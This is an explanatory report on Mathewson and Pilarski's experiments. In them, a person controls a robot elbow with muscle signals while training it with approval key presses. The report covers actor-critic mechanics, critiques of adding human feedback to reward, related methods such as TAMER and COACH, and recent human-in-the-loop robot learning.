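# Patrick Pilarski and Kory Mathewson on controlling a machine and training it at the same time

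## Why one person would both control a machine and train it

Interactive machine learning is the study of systems that learn from the people who use them. In 2016 and 2017, Kory Mathewson and Patrick Pilarski, then both at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, worked on a demanding case in which a person steered a robot arm with muscle signals while also indicating approval or disapproval of its movements. The robot learned from this feedback. It stood in for a powered artificial limb.

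Pilarski trained as an electrical engineer, is a professor in the University of Alberta's Department of Medicine, and co-founded DeepMind's Edmonton office in 2017 and co-led it until 2023, according to the university's profile *Patrick Pilarski, PhD, BASc, ICD.D*. Mathewson has a master's degree in biomedical engineering and a University of Alberta doctorate in computing science, and is now a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Google Research's profile *Kory Mathewson*.

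Mathewson and Pilarski wrote four papers as a pair. The first, *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (2016), was a preliminary report with one volunteer. Two more followed in 2017. In *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users Through Interaction*, software simulated the person. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* was a study of thirteen people. The fourth, *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), is advice for designers. They also wrote with larger groups, beginning with *Prosthetic Devices as Goal-Seeking Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and Mathewson, 2015). Richard Sutton did much of the early work on the learning method that all these experiments use.

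### Many joints, few signals

A powered artificial arm has motors at its joints, which the user controls by contracting muscles. A contracting muscle produces a small electrical signal that a metal electrode on the skin can detect. Recording these signals is called electromyography, or EMG. The electrodes sit inside the socket, the moulded shell that fits over what remains of the limb. In a simple arrangement, one pair lies over the biceps and another over the triceps, and a controller uses the strength of the two signals to bend or straighten the elbow.

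That is adequate for one joint. But Pilarski and Hebert (2017) explain in *Upper and Lower Limb Robotic Prostheses* that someone who has lost an arm above the elbow may have only one or two regions of muscle that give distinct commands. The same person needs an elbow, a wrist that bends and turns, and a hand with several grips. The higher the amputation, the more joints the device must replace and the fewer muscles remain to direct them. Better hardware makes the mismatch worse by adding movements to control. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) shows an advanced arm with more than 20 independent movements.

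Wearers usually get around the shortage by controlling one joint at a time and sending a separate signal to switch to the next joint on a fixed list. A natural arm picks up a small object by bending the wrist and closing the fingers at the same time, but the wearer has to make these movements one after the other. Pilarski and Hebert report that users of forearm prostheses have asked for this kind of combined movement, with almost no lag. Recent estimates put the ideal delay between muscle contraction and motion at 100 to 125 milliseconds.

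In the lecture *Real-time Machine Learning for Assistive Medical Robotics*, Pilarski (2011) cited a survey in which people's main reasons for giving up on these devices were unintuitive control, too little information coming back from the limb, and too few functions. Prosthetics researchers call that information "feedback". Mathewson and Pilarski instead use the word for the approval or disapproval a person gives the machine for what it does, and the rest of this report follows their usage.

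A controller that stays as the clinic left it can stop suiting its wearer. The prosthetist adjusts the amplification of each signal and the wearer practises until the arm is usable. But the limb swells and shrinks over a day, muscle wastes, the socket slips under load, and the electrodes no longer sit where they did. The wearer's aims change as well. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues gave the example of an amputee who wants to zip up a new backpack. The goal is clear, but even in the clinic it may be hard to express as controller settings or as a choice among the device's existing gestures. Retuning takes expert knowledge of the patient's physiology and the hardware, so most wearers cannot improve their own limb at home.

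One response is to let the arm control part of the movement. For example, the wearer might start a grasp and the arm complete it, or the arm might tighten its grip when an object begins to slip. According to research reviewed in *Communicative capital* (Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, 2022), some autonomy of this kind lets a wearer move several joints at once with no more muscle signals than before. Some commercial arms already learn a little. In a training session, the wearer performs a set of contractions, and software learns which muscle pattern stands for which movement. The wearer can then command more movements than with a conventional controller, which needs a pair of opposing muscles for each one. The drawback is that this requires a training session and later adjustments.

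Autonomy narrows the gap between joints and signals, but somebody has to teach the arm how to use that autonomy. The wearer is the obvious teacher because, unlike a clinician, who is there only for appointments, the wearer is there whenever the arm moves, sees each mistake, and is the only person who knows what the movement was for. But teaching adds to the wearer's work, since the wearer is also controlling the arm.

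### Learning from reward

Most wearers could recognise a good movement, but few could specify the motor commands behind it. Reinforcement learning suits such teachers because nobody has to supply the correct action. The machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, where a reward is a number.

Take a single elbow joint. Many times a second the learner registers a situation, which here consists of the joint's present angle and the current muscle signal. It takes an action, such as bending by a few hundredths of a radian (a radian is about 57 degrees), and a reward follows. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Training changes the policy so that the total

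r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

grows, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The 2011 study set γ at 0.99 with a step for every 5 milliseconds of muscle data. A reward half a second away, 100 steps later, therefore still carries about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. That is enough to make it worthwhile to start bending before the elbow reaches the position that earns the reward.

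A program can compute the reward from the task, for instance by giving one when the elbow is close to a target angle. This is called environmental reward. Someone must define the target beforehand, though, which is difficult for a task like zipping up a backpack. Alternatively, a person can watch and press a key for "good" or "bad". Training a learner through such feedback as it acts is called interactive shaping.

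Pilarski and Mathewson used actor-critic learning, which divides the learner into two parts. The actor holds the policy, which gives an average movement and a spread for each situation. The actor draws each movement at random from the bell curve these define, so it keeps trying variations. The critic predicts how much reward lies ahead. After every step, the learner compares the critic's earlier prediction with the reward that arrived plus the critic's prediction from the elbow's new position. The difference is the temporal-difference error.

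Suppose the wearer's forearm is tense, the actor happens to bend the elbow further than usual, and the outcome is better than the critic predicted. The error is then positive, so the critic raises its prediction for that situation, and the actor shifts its average towards the larger bend for that combination of angle and muscle signal. A negative error changes both in the opposite direction. An actor could learn without a critic, but it might need a great many trials to find the trend because individual results vary so much. The method also suits a limb with a small on-board computer because each update is quick and the learner stores no history of past movements, so its memory needs do not grow.

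The wearer of such an arm sends it control signals to direct its movement and feedback on whether the movement was right. At the start of training, the arm has no learned response to a flexed wrist, and it acquires one only through reward. Suppose the wearer flexes the wrist to bend the elbow, but the elbow straightens. Flexing harder sends a stronger control signal, but this does not help because the policy still ties that muscle pattern to the wrong movement. Pressing the "bad" key does not move the arm, but it lowers the reward for what the arm has just done. Over many such presses, the policy changes until flexing the wrist bends the elbow.

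### The 2011 forerunner

Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues tested the teaching half of this arrangement in 2011, five years before Mathewson and Pilarski's first paper as a pair. As far as they knew, no earlier method of control by muscle signals let a user teach new movements during operation using only a single number as the training signal.

Their arm was a simulation of a small hobby robot, about half the size of a human arm, and the learner drove its wrist and elbow joints. The muscle signals came from one able-bodied person with electrodes over the biceps, the triceps and the two muscle groups that bend and extend the wrist. Every ten seconds, this person followed a cue to reach, relax or pull back the arm. The team made two recordings of about five minutes each on different days, one for training and one for testing. At each step the learner received the two joint angles and two muscle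 readings (biceps minus triceps, wrist flexors minus wrist extensors) and set a speed for each joint. Its task was to move the simulated arm into the posture that matched the person's current activity.

The learner first practised controlling one joint for 100,000 steps while the simulation moved the other joint correctly. It then did the same with the joints swapped, and only after that controlled both. The team found that training in stages shortened the learning and made the job easier for the human trainer.

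Pilarski and colleagues ran the task with two kinds of reward. In the automatic version, the learner received +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of their targets and −0.5 at all other times, for 750,000 steps. In the human version, a person watched a picture of the arm with the target posture laid over it and pressed a key to give +0.5 or −0.5 whenever feedback seemed warranted. Without a new key press, the reward faded to zero. This version ran for 300,000 steps and took the person less than ten minutes.

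In both versions, the joints stayed on target for most of the evaluation, on the training recording and on a test recording that was new to the learner. The human-trained arm was consistently a little too high or too low in some postures, which the team attributed to the trainer judging by eye what was close enough. The arm was also still somewhat shaky. The actor's spread started at 1,023, equal to the largest speed command the arm accepts. By the end it had dropped below 1 for the relaxed posture but was much larger for the other two, under 200 for reaching and under 400 for pulling back. More human training reduced the spread further.

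The study's result suggests that a few minutes of key presses can be enough to teach a two-joint movement to a learner that starts with no information about what the muscle signals mean. It does not show that a person teaches faster than a formula, although the run with human rewards lasted 300,000 steps and the run with automatic rewards lasted 750,000. The team fixed both lengths in advance and did not report how the automatic version was performing after 300,000 steps. They also judged accuracy from plots, without an error figure for either run. The two rewards carried different information as well. The automatic rule gave the same −0.5 for a near miss as for a wild swing, whereas a person can press "good" for a movement that is heading the right way.

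Pilarski and colleagues also saw a danger in relying on a human teacher. When feedback no longer matches the critic's predictions, the temporal-difference error grows, the actor's spread widens, and the arm starts trying new movements again. This helps if the wearer's aims have changed, but it can spoil a working policy if the wearer is only tired or inconsistent. One option is to switch learning off after training, but the team preferred to look for ways to keep the reward steady when the wearer is less attentive.

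The 2011 set-up did not strain the trainer's attention, because the muscle signals were a recording, replayed over and over, and the trainer had only to watch and press keys. The recording stayed the same whatever the arm did, while a live wearer who sees the elbow go the wrong way may tense harder or let go, which changes the signals the system is learning to interpret. At 5 milliseconds a step, the 300,000 steps amount to 25 minutes of muscle activity, but human involvement was under ten minutes, so either the simulation ran faster than real time or the trainer took no part in some of it. Nobody in the study had to control the arm and judge it at the same time. In 2016 Mathewson and Pilarski identified the open question as how well one person can supply control and training signals together, when doing so is unintuitive and may take a great deal of concentration.

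## How control and feedback enter the learning system

In Mathewson and Pilarski's experiments, a person controls the machine with muscle signals and gives feedback by pressing a key. The learner receives the muscle signals as part of the situation it responds to, and the key presses as part of its reward.

The robot was a Nao, a small humanoid, or a simulation of one. A fixed program repeatedly bent and straightened one of its elbows, and the learner had to make the other elbow match. In the experiments with people, the person wore a Myo armband with eight muscle sensors. They flexed their wrist when the programmed arm bent and relaxed it when the arm straightened. Laptop keys were used to signal approval (+1) or disapproval (−0.5). The learner chose a new movement about every 30 milliseconds.

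### From muscle signal to features

In 2016 Mathewson and Pilarski reduced the armband's eight channels to one number. They made all the readings positive, averaged the sensors over the muscles that flex the wrist, and subtracted the average over the muscles that extend it. A running average then smoothed the result:

signal(t+1) = 0.95 × signal(t) + 0.05 × |reading(t)|

Each new reading counts for only 5 per cent of the filtered signal, so brief spikes have little effect, but the filter also adds delay. If it ran once per learning step, a sudden contraction would need 20 steps, about 0.6 seconds, to move the signal 64 per cent of the way to its new level. Mathewson and Pilarski considered this processing unnecessary in theory, but it saved memory and let the learner find a good policy sooner.

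The learner's state consists of this muscle signal and the current elbow angle, both scaled from 0 to 1. The state does not include the target angle, so the muscle signal is the learner's only evidence of where the elbow should be. When the elbow is half bent, for example, the learner should bend it further if the forearm is tense and straighten it if the forearm is relaxed.

Because both numbers vary continuously, the learner could never visit every combination. Tile coding therefore treats the state as a point on a square and covers the square with many grids, some coarse and some fine, each slightly offset from the others. The point falls into one cell of each grid, and the feature vector x(s) has a 1 for each of those cells and a 0 for all the rest. Nearby states share most of their cells, so what the learner learns at one angle also applies to similar angles, while the finer grids still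 allow different responses a little further away.

### Choosing a movement and assigning credit

The actor keeps two weights for every cell. Adding up the weights of the active cells gives the average movement μ and, through an exponential that keeps it positive, the spread σ:

μ = w_μ · x(s)

σ = exp(w_σ · x(s))

The actor then draws the action a, a change in elbow angle, from a normal distribution with that average and spread. All weights start at zero, which makes the first average 0 and the first spread 1 radian. In the 2017 user study, Mathewson and Pilarski capped each movement at 0.1 radians, so at first the elbow would make the largest permitted move, in a random direction, on more than 90% of steps. The spread can shrink with training, but never below 0.01 radians.

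The critic's prediction is also a sum of weights, v · x(s). With r for the reward and s′ for the state after the movement, the temporal-difference error is:

δ = r + γ v · x(s′) − v · x(s)

Here the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Good results often depend on movements made a few steps earlier. Eligibility traces handle this by keeping a fading record of recent states and actions, which the learner multiplies by the error when it updates the weights. For the critic and for the actor's average, the updates are:

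e_v ← min[1, 0.63 e_v + x(s)], then v ← v + α_v δ e_v

e_μ ← 0.3 e_μ + (a − μ) x(s), then w_μ ← w_μ + α_μ δ e_μ

Each α is a step size that limits how far one update can go. The factor 0.63 is the critic's trace decay of 0.7 times the discount of 0.9. In the actor's trace, the sign of (a − μ) shows whether the movement was larger or smaller than average, and so which way a good result should shift the average. The spread has its own update of the same form, with (a − μ)² − σ² in place of (a − μ). When a movement turns out well, the spread widens if the movement was unusually far from the average and narrows if it was close.

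The actor's record is very short. With a decay of 0.3, a movement keeps less than 3 per cent of its weight after three steps, so nearly all credit goes to movements made in the last tenth of a second.

### Where the person connects

Mathewson and Pilarski called their 2017 general diagram of such systems the General Interactive Learning Framework. The ordinary reinforcement learning loop between learner and environment is at its centre, and the person connects to it through three main channels. The first carries feedback to a "feedback interface", here the keyboard and its software, which turns key presses into a number. The second carries control signals to a "state interface", here the armband and the filter, which turns muscle activity into part of the state. The third is a display, here the robot on the screen, which shows the person what the robot is doing.

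The framework also allows a person to act directly on the environment or the learner, for instance by pushing the arm. The display can include information about the learner's chosen action that the environment does not reveal. The diagram therefore covers far more than muscle signals and key presses. But it does not specify what the learner should do with the number from the feedback interface, and most of the later criticism concerns that choice.

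Mathewson and Pilarski chose to add it to the environmental reward:

r = r_human + r_environment

In the user study, the environmental reward was 1 when the elbow was within 0.05 radians of its target and otherwise a negative number that grew with the distance. Suppose it is −0.2, and the critic's predictions are 0.5 for the old state and 0.6 for the new one. With no key press, the error is

δ = −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.16

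and the actor moves its average away from the movement it has just tried. If the person presses "good" on that step, the reward becomes 0.8 and the error +0.84. The actor now moves its average towards the same movement, by about five times as much. A "bad" press would have made the error −0.66. A single press can thus overrule the environmental reward on the step where it lands, although most steps have no press at all.

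The press also changes the critic. If the person pressed "good" on every visit to this state, and the prediction for the next state stayed at 0.6, the critic's prediction for this state would rise to 1.34 and the error would fall to zero. A visit without a press would then produce an error of −1. So a person who stopped pressing because the arm was doing well would, for a while, discourage the behaviour they had been rewarding.

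### Spreading one press over time

A person presses a key every second or so at most, while the learner acts 33 times a second. To stretch each press over more than one step, Mathewson and Pilarski carried a fraction of the previous step's human reward into the next:

r(t+1) = smear × r(t) + new key press

In their simulation paper, Mathewson and Pilarski called the fraction of a press's value that carries over to the next step "smear", and they tried values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.5, a press is worth 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and about 0.03 after five steps. At 0.9, it is still worth 0.12 after 20 steps. The 2016 paper and the user study both used 0.01, so a press is worth 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 on successive steps, and almost nothing carries over. A higher smear also increases the total value of a press, which is about 1 at 0.01, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. Comparisons between smear values therefore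 reflect differences in both the strength and the duration of feedback.

Smear applies feedback to the steps after the press, but the person is judging something that has already happened. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people's feedback typically lags the event by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which is 7 to 27 of the Nao's learning steps. In their user study, Mathewson and Pilarski measured a delay of about 20 steps between the robot's movement and the person's muscle signal, rather than a key press. Some of that delay may come from the smoothing filter.

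The traces decay too quickly to make up for such a lag. After 20 steps, the critic's trace has fallen to about a ten-thousandth of its original strength and the actor's to less than a billionth. Even after seven steps, the short end of the range, the actor's trace retains only 0.02 per cent. The learning system therefore credits the press to whatever the elbow is doing when the key goes down.

The task made this fault easy to miss. In the user study, one full cycle lasted 800 steps, or 24 seconds, and the programmed elbow spent most of it at rest in one of two positions. While the target is still and the learner's elbow is near it, the state 20 steps ago is almost the same as the state now, so a late press updates roughly the right cells. The press is still matched to the wrong movement, because the actor has drawn 20 new random movements since. By the equations above, such presses push the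 actor's average up about as often as down, but consistently raise the critic's prediction for the posture. The actor can then learn from the critic, since movements towards that posture start to produce positive errors. Late feedback can therefore teach the learner where the elbow should rest, but not directly how to get there. In a continuous movement, such as reaching for a moving object, the posture would have changed by the time the press arrived, so the critic's prediction would rise for the wrong posture.

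### Objections to treating feedback as reward

A learner that maximises the sum of the environmental reward and human feedback is no longer learning the task that the environmental reward defines. Mathewson and Pilarski noted this in 2016 and warned that inconsistent feedback would keep changing the task and could make learning unstable. How much this matters depends on who sets the goal. On the Nao robot, the programmed arm determined the correct answer, so feedback could only help the learner find it or mislead it. When a prosthesis wearer has a new backpack to zip up, the wearer's judgement defines the task, and the wearer may want their feedback to override the built-in reward.

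The objection about loops holds even then. Suppose a person presses "good" whenever the elbow returns to its target and "bad" whenever it leaves. If these count as +1 and −0.5, each round trip earns 0.5 before discounting. An elbow that stays on target earns nothing, because the person has no reason to press either button. A learner trained only on this feedback therefore has an incentive to leave the target and return. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which treating feedback as reward often produced such cycles. Adding an environmental reward of 1 for every step on target means the learner loses reward when it leaves, which is an argument for combining the two sources.

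Mathewson and Pilarski suggested potential-based shaping as a remedy. The designer assigns a number Φ to every state and adds

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. If the elbow goes from posture A to posture B and back, the terms for B cancel, and the extra reward comes to exactly what two steps of staying at A would have earned. Loops gain nothing. More generally, as *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out, the extra reward lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best.

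Key presses do not fit this formula, because a press rates a movement and Φ depends only on the state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes how Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to solve this problem by learning a changing potential from whatever advice a person gives. But Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that later work found the method could still alter the best policy.

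Another difficulty is that people's feedback depends on what they have come to expect from the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online volunteers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares, scoring each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route, avoiding the forbidden squares but making a detour. People who had earlier seen the dog behave badly gave its first step an average of +9.8. Those who had seen it take the detour all along gave −18.3, and those who had seen it do better gave −10.8. A reward function cannot represent these differences, because it gives an action in a given state the same value whatever the learner did before.

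### TAMER and COACH

Two older approaches do not treat feedback as reward. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the learner builds a model of the trainer to predict what feedback each possible action would receive, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future feedback, because a person who presses "good" is assumed to have already considered where the action leads. The learner therefore has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect more presses. To allow for delayed feedback, TAMER can divide each press among several recent actions.

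*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) combined this model with an ordinary task reward. Knox and Stone use "MDP reward" to mean environmental reward, and "simultaneous" refers to the two sources of reward. The trainer, one of the two authors, watched and pressed buttons but did not control anything. Knox and Stone noted that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had already added human reward directly to task reward, with a learner in a virtual kitchen.

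Knox and Stone compared four ways of using the trainer model on two standard simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Using it only to influence which action the learner chose worked best. Adding its predictions to the reward worked worst, and on the pole problem the results did not differ significantly from learning from task reward alone. This is only indirect evidence against Mathewson and Pilarski's sum, because Knox and Stone added a model's predictions at every step rather than occasional key presses, and their learner was not an actor-critic.

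COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed, interprets feedback relative to what the learner already does. Its central quantity is the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the reward to expect after taking this action, and V is the reward to expect from the policy's usual behaviour. The temporal-difference error is an estimate of the advantage, so COACH removes the critic and replaces the error with the person's feedback. In the worked example, a "good" press would give the actor an update of +1 instead of +0.84, whatever the critic had predicted. A step without a press would change nothing, so a trainer who stops pressing once the arm performs well does no damage. COACH also credits each press to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, a correction that smear lacks.

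MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot. Their proof that it converges assumes that feedback follows the advantage, which a trainer can only estimate by watching. COACH stops learning when the person stops giving feedback, whereas Mathewson and Pilarski's learner can continue on environmental reward. Both 2017 papers cite an early version of COACH, and the simulation paper describes COACH's interpretation of feedback as worth exploring, but Mathewson and Pilarski continued to add human feedback to environmental reward.

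### Feedback in recent robot learning

In much of the robot learning of 2025 and 2026, people correct a robot by taking over its controls when it makes a mistake, instead of pressing keys. A takeover is both a control signal and feedback, because it shows that the person disapproves of what the robot was doing and demonstrates an alternative.

Methods differ in how they use a person's takeover. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, which converts the start of a takeover into a negative reward, and HIL-SERL, which stores the person's corrections as training data. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a method from the company Physical Intelligence to train robots to fold laundry and make espresso. The method bases reward on whether each attempt succeeded, uses a learned value function to estimate each action's advantage, and adds human corrections to the training data. *Closing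 the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this method and labels every correction as good, whatever its estimated advantage. *ROVE* (2026) instead treats corrections as mixed in quality, because a humanoid robot is hard to steer well.

In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a takeover as a comparison in which the person preferred their own action to the one the robot was about to take. The comparison trains the actor towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one. It is never added to the reward, so it doesn't change the task. The comparison's weight shrinks as the critic's rating of the robot's own action rises to match that of the person's, which lets the robot eventually outperform the person.

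Recent work on timing assigns blame to what the robot did before a person took over. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how far along a task is, and used it to find the stretch before each takeover where progress slipped. They lowered the critic's targets for that stretch, with the largest reductions near its end. On five tasks with a real robot arm, average success rose from 58.0 per cent with HIL-SERL to 82.5 per cent. This gain reflects the whole method, which also trains the actor directly on the person's corrections.

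Delay is still a problem. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that systems in simulated driving and humanoid tasks learn less from late takeovers than from prompt ones, because late takeovers show how to escape a crash but not how to avoid drifting towards it. The human supervisors sometimes reacted too slowly and sometimes waited to see whether the robot would recover. Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor afterwards roughly how late each intervention was, and use the answer to infer which earlier actions caused the problem.

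People also still train learners by watching them and scoring them continuously, the closest modern equivalent of the key press. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recordings of 50 people scoring learners in three simulated games. The system that collected the scores, GUIDE, added them to the task reward, as Mathewson and Pilarski had. Ji and Chen found that similar behaviour from the same learner often received very different scores. They attribute this to shifting standards, although lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. They therefore compare scores only within five-second windows, so that a person's standard has little time to change, and treat small differences as ties.

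Takeovers are a poor fit for a powered arm because they require a person who can steer the whole robot whenever necessary. The wearer has too few muscle signals to do that, which is why the arm needs to learn. Wearers could still give simple approval or disapproval, without necessarily using a hand. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), software decoded a person's brain signals into a continuous reward for a simulated robot arm. The arm learned to move objects around obstacles about as well as it did with a detailed reward written by hand.

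## What the three experiments found

In all three experiments, the learner moved one of the Nao's elbows to match the other, programmed one. The main measure was mean absolute angular error, the average distance in radians between the learner's elbow and its target. Mathewson and Pilarski usually calculated it over the last 5,000 steps, or two and a half minutes, to leave out the wild movements at the start. The elbow's full range is about 1.5 radians, so an error of 0.1 is fairly small.

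| | 2016 trial | 2017 simulation | 2017 user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | None | 13 |
| Length of a run | 40,000 steps (20 minutes) | 10,000 steps (5 minutes) | 10,400 steps (5.2 minutes) |
| "On target" means within | 0.1 radians | 0.1 radians | 0.05 radians |
| Environmental penalty when off target | Fixed or graded by distance | Graded by distance | Graded by distance |
| Smear | 0.01 | 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.01 |

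### One volunteer, four kinds of reward

The 2016 volunteer was a healthy 28-year-old man. Mathewson and Pilarski compared four reward schemes: a fixed environmental reward (+1 on target, −0.5 elsewhere), a graded one whose penalty grew with distance, the volunteer's key presses alone, and key presses added to the fixed reward. Some runs used the physical robot and live muscle signals, and others used simulated versions of one or both.

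Key presses alone gave the worst results. Mathewson and Pilarski blamed noise in the feedback and possible faults in how they had spread, or smeared, each press over time. The scarcity of presses probably mattered too. At a smear of 0.01, someone who presses once a second leaves 32 of every 33 steps with almost no reward, while an environmental reward arrives at every step.

Adding key-press feedback to the fixed reward appeared to help. In a run that Mathewson and Pilarski present as representative, the elbow followed its target closely after about 15,000 steps, or seven and a half minutes. On the simulated robot, the error was larger with the fixed reward alone than with feedback added. The physical robot, with live muscle signals and feedback, scored within the spread of the simulated runs, although physical hardware generally did worse. They suggested that feedback may have compensated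 for this disadvantage, but chance variation between runs could produce the same result, and they reported no significance tests. They had also tuned the learner's settings on the simulated robot, which may have worsened the physical robot's performance.

They wrote that controlling the machine and judging it at the same time was demanding, and that the feedback could become noisy if the person lost concentration or got confused about what the keys meant. They did not measure how demanding it was, so the 2016 evidence for this comes from one man's experience.

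Mathewson and Pilarski later described this trial more confidently than its data support. In 2016 they wrote that there "may be benefit" in adding human feedback. In the user study a year later, they cited the same trial as evidence that feedback "significantly improves learning" when the environmental penalty is fixed.

### 232 runs with simulated people

For the simulation, Mathewson and Pilarski wrote software that produced the muscle signal and pressed the keys. At each step it gave feedback with a probability of 3, 5 or 9 per cent, and the feedback was correct 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. They also used three values of smear, which made 27 combinations. They reported 232 runs across these combinations and used 60 runs without feedback as a baseline.

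The baseline runs ended with an average error of 0.22 radians. The best combination averaged 0.12 over seven runs, and the worst averaged 0.38 over four. Mathewson and Pilarski concluded that human feedback improves performance.

The details fit that conclusion badly. The feedback was correct only 60 per cent of the time in the best combination and 90 per cent of the time in the worst. Pilarski and Mathewson also give the best combination's feedback rate as 6 per cent, which is not one of the three rates they say they tested. This may be a misprint, but it leaves unclear which setting did best. When they averaged over the other settings, lower feedback rates did better and accuracy made no clear difference.

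By a rough calculation, the best setting involved almost no feedback. Suppose the simulated presses were worth +1 and −0.5, like the real ones, and "correct" meant approving when the elbow was on target and disapproving when it was off. The best setting would then have added an average of 0.05 per step on target and 0.01 off target, compared with an environmental reward of 1. (The second figure is positive because a mistaken "good" is worth twice as much as a correct "bad".) The worst setting would have added 0.77 on target and subtracted 0.32 off target, which is strong and mostly accurate guidance. Its smear of 0.9 may have caused the poor result, because each press went on rewarding or punishing whatever the elbow did over the next 20 or so steps.

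Luck could also explain much of the gap. The baseline's standard error of 0.02 over 60 runs implies that single runs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If feedback had no effect, averages of seven runs would scatter around 0.22 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the lowest of 27 such averages would typically be near 0.10. A best result of 0.12 is therefore unremarkable, although this estimate assumes the errors are normally distributed, which they may not be. The worst result, 0.38 with a standard error of 0.18, is even weaker evidence, because three runs at 0.20 and one failed run at 0.92 would give exactly those figures.

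Even a cleaner result would have left the main question open, because the software had no attention to divide. It was equally likely to press a key at every step, however difficult the control task was at that moment.

### Thirteen people

The user study was the first of the three to compare doing both jobs with doing each alone. Each of the 13 participants completed three runs in random order. In one run they supplied only the muscle signal, and in another they supplied only feedback while software produced the muscle signal. In the remaining run they did both, with the armband on the right arm and the left hand on the keys. The graded environmental reward was present in all three runs.

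The learner settled into a stable policy under all three conditions. Mathewson and Pilarski found no significant difference in how long this took, in the final error, or in the muscle signal's average distance from an ideal signal. The signal seemed more variable when people also gave feedback, and they changed it more slowly and sometimes made mistakes. For some participants, the elbow tracked worse in the combined condition, and several people said it was difficult to concentrate on both jobs.

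The paper is inconsistent about how much feedback people give. According to the abstract, the results suggest that people give less when they are also controlling the robot. But in the results section, Mathewson and Pilarski report no significant difference in the number of presses, only a tendency for individuals to give more feedback when they had nothing else to do. This tendency is plausible, but these data do not establish it.

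They also concluded that people can give feedback without sacrificing the quality of their control signals. A non-significant difference among 13 people is weak support for this. If doing both jobs worsened the muscle signal by half a standard deviation, measured on the differences between each person's two runs, a standard paired test on 13 people would detect it less than four times in ten. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the effect would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations. To show that control is unharmed, researchers would have to decide beforehand how much harm would matter, then collect enough data to rule that much out.

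The measure of muscle-signal quality was also insensitive to slower reactions, the kind of harm one would expect from giving feedback. In each 800-step cycle the target moved twice, and people took about 20 steps to respond each time. Mathewson and Pilarski give this delay as 660 milliseconds, although 20 steps of 30 milliseconds come to 600. Reaction time therefore made the signal wrong for about 5 per cent of the cycle. Doubling it would have raised that figure to only 10 per cent. A wearer reaching for a cup would notice an extra 0.6 seconds, but an average over the whole cycle could easily hide it.

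The final tracking error had a similar weakness, because feedback could add little in this task. The graded penalty already indicated at every step how far the elbow was from its target, and the learner succeeded even when nobody pressed a key. Mathewson and Pilarski acknowledged that the task was easy, and their simulated runs indicated that the on-target threshold and the length of the run limited the elbow's accuracy. The elbow might have tracked almost as well even if divided attention had ruined the feedback.

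Their choice of smear weakened the feedback further. They cite the simulation for the value of 0.01 that they used with the 13 people, but the simulation had not tested a value that low. The lowest value they list there is 0.2, and the best combination used 0.5. The evidence for 0.5 is poor, for the reasons above, so a higher smear might not have helped.

People gave noticeably less feedback when the target moved, and resumed once the robot had settled. Mathewson and Pilarski suggest that the movement distracted people, who had to watch the joint and correct their own wrist position. Participants' comments suggest they also had a deliberate strategy of first training the elbow to hold still, then working on the changes between positions. Feedback was therefore scarcest during the movements, which matter most for a prosthesis.

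Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, with some pressing more than 400 times in a run (about 1.3 times per second) and others fewer. The people who pressed most also tended to have more accurate elbows. This could mean that more feedback trains a better policy, or equally that trainers have more occasions to press "good" when the elbow is tracking well. With 13 people, the split may not be real.

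### When the trainer only has to judge

Feedback did clearly improve learning in a study where people had nothing to control. The study, *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards* (Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues, 2017), was part of work towards devices that move a paralysed arm by stimulating its muscles. Ten people watched animations of a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. After each two-second reach, they had four seconds to rate it from −2 to +2. Each person rated 2,500 reaches over five sessions of about an hour.

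Jagodnik and colleagues used an actor-critic learner and added the ratings to an automated reward, much as Mathewson and Pilarski had added key presses. By the last session, arms trained with ratings reached the target and stayed there significantly more often than arms trained on the automated reward alone. On 500 new reaches, the arms trained with ratings succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the conventional controller whose behaviour the learner had started from.

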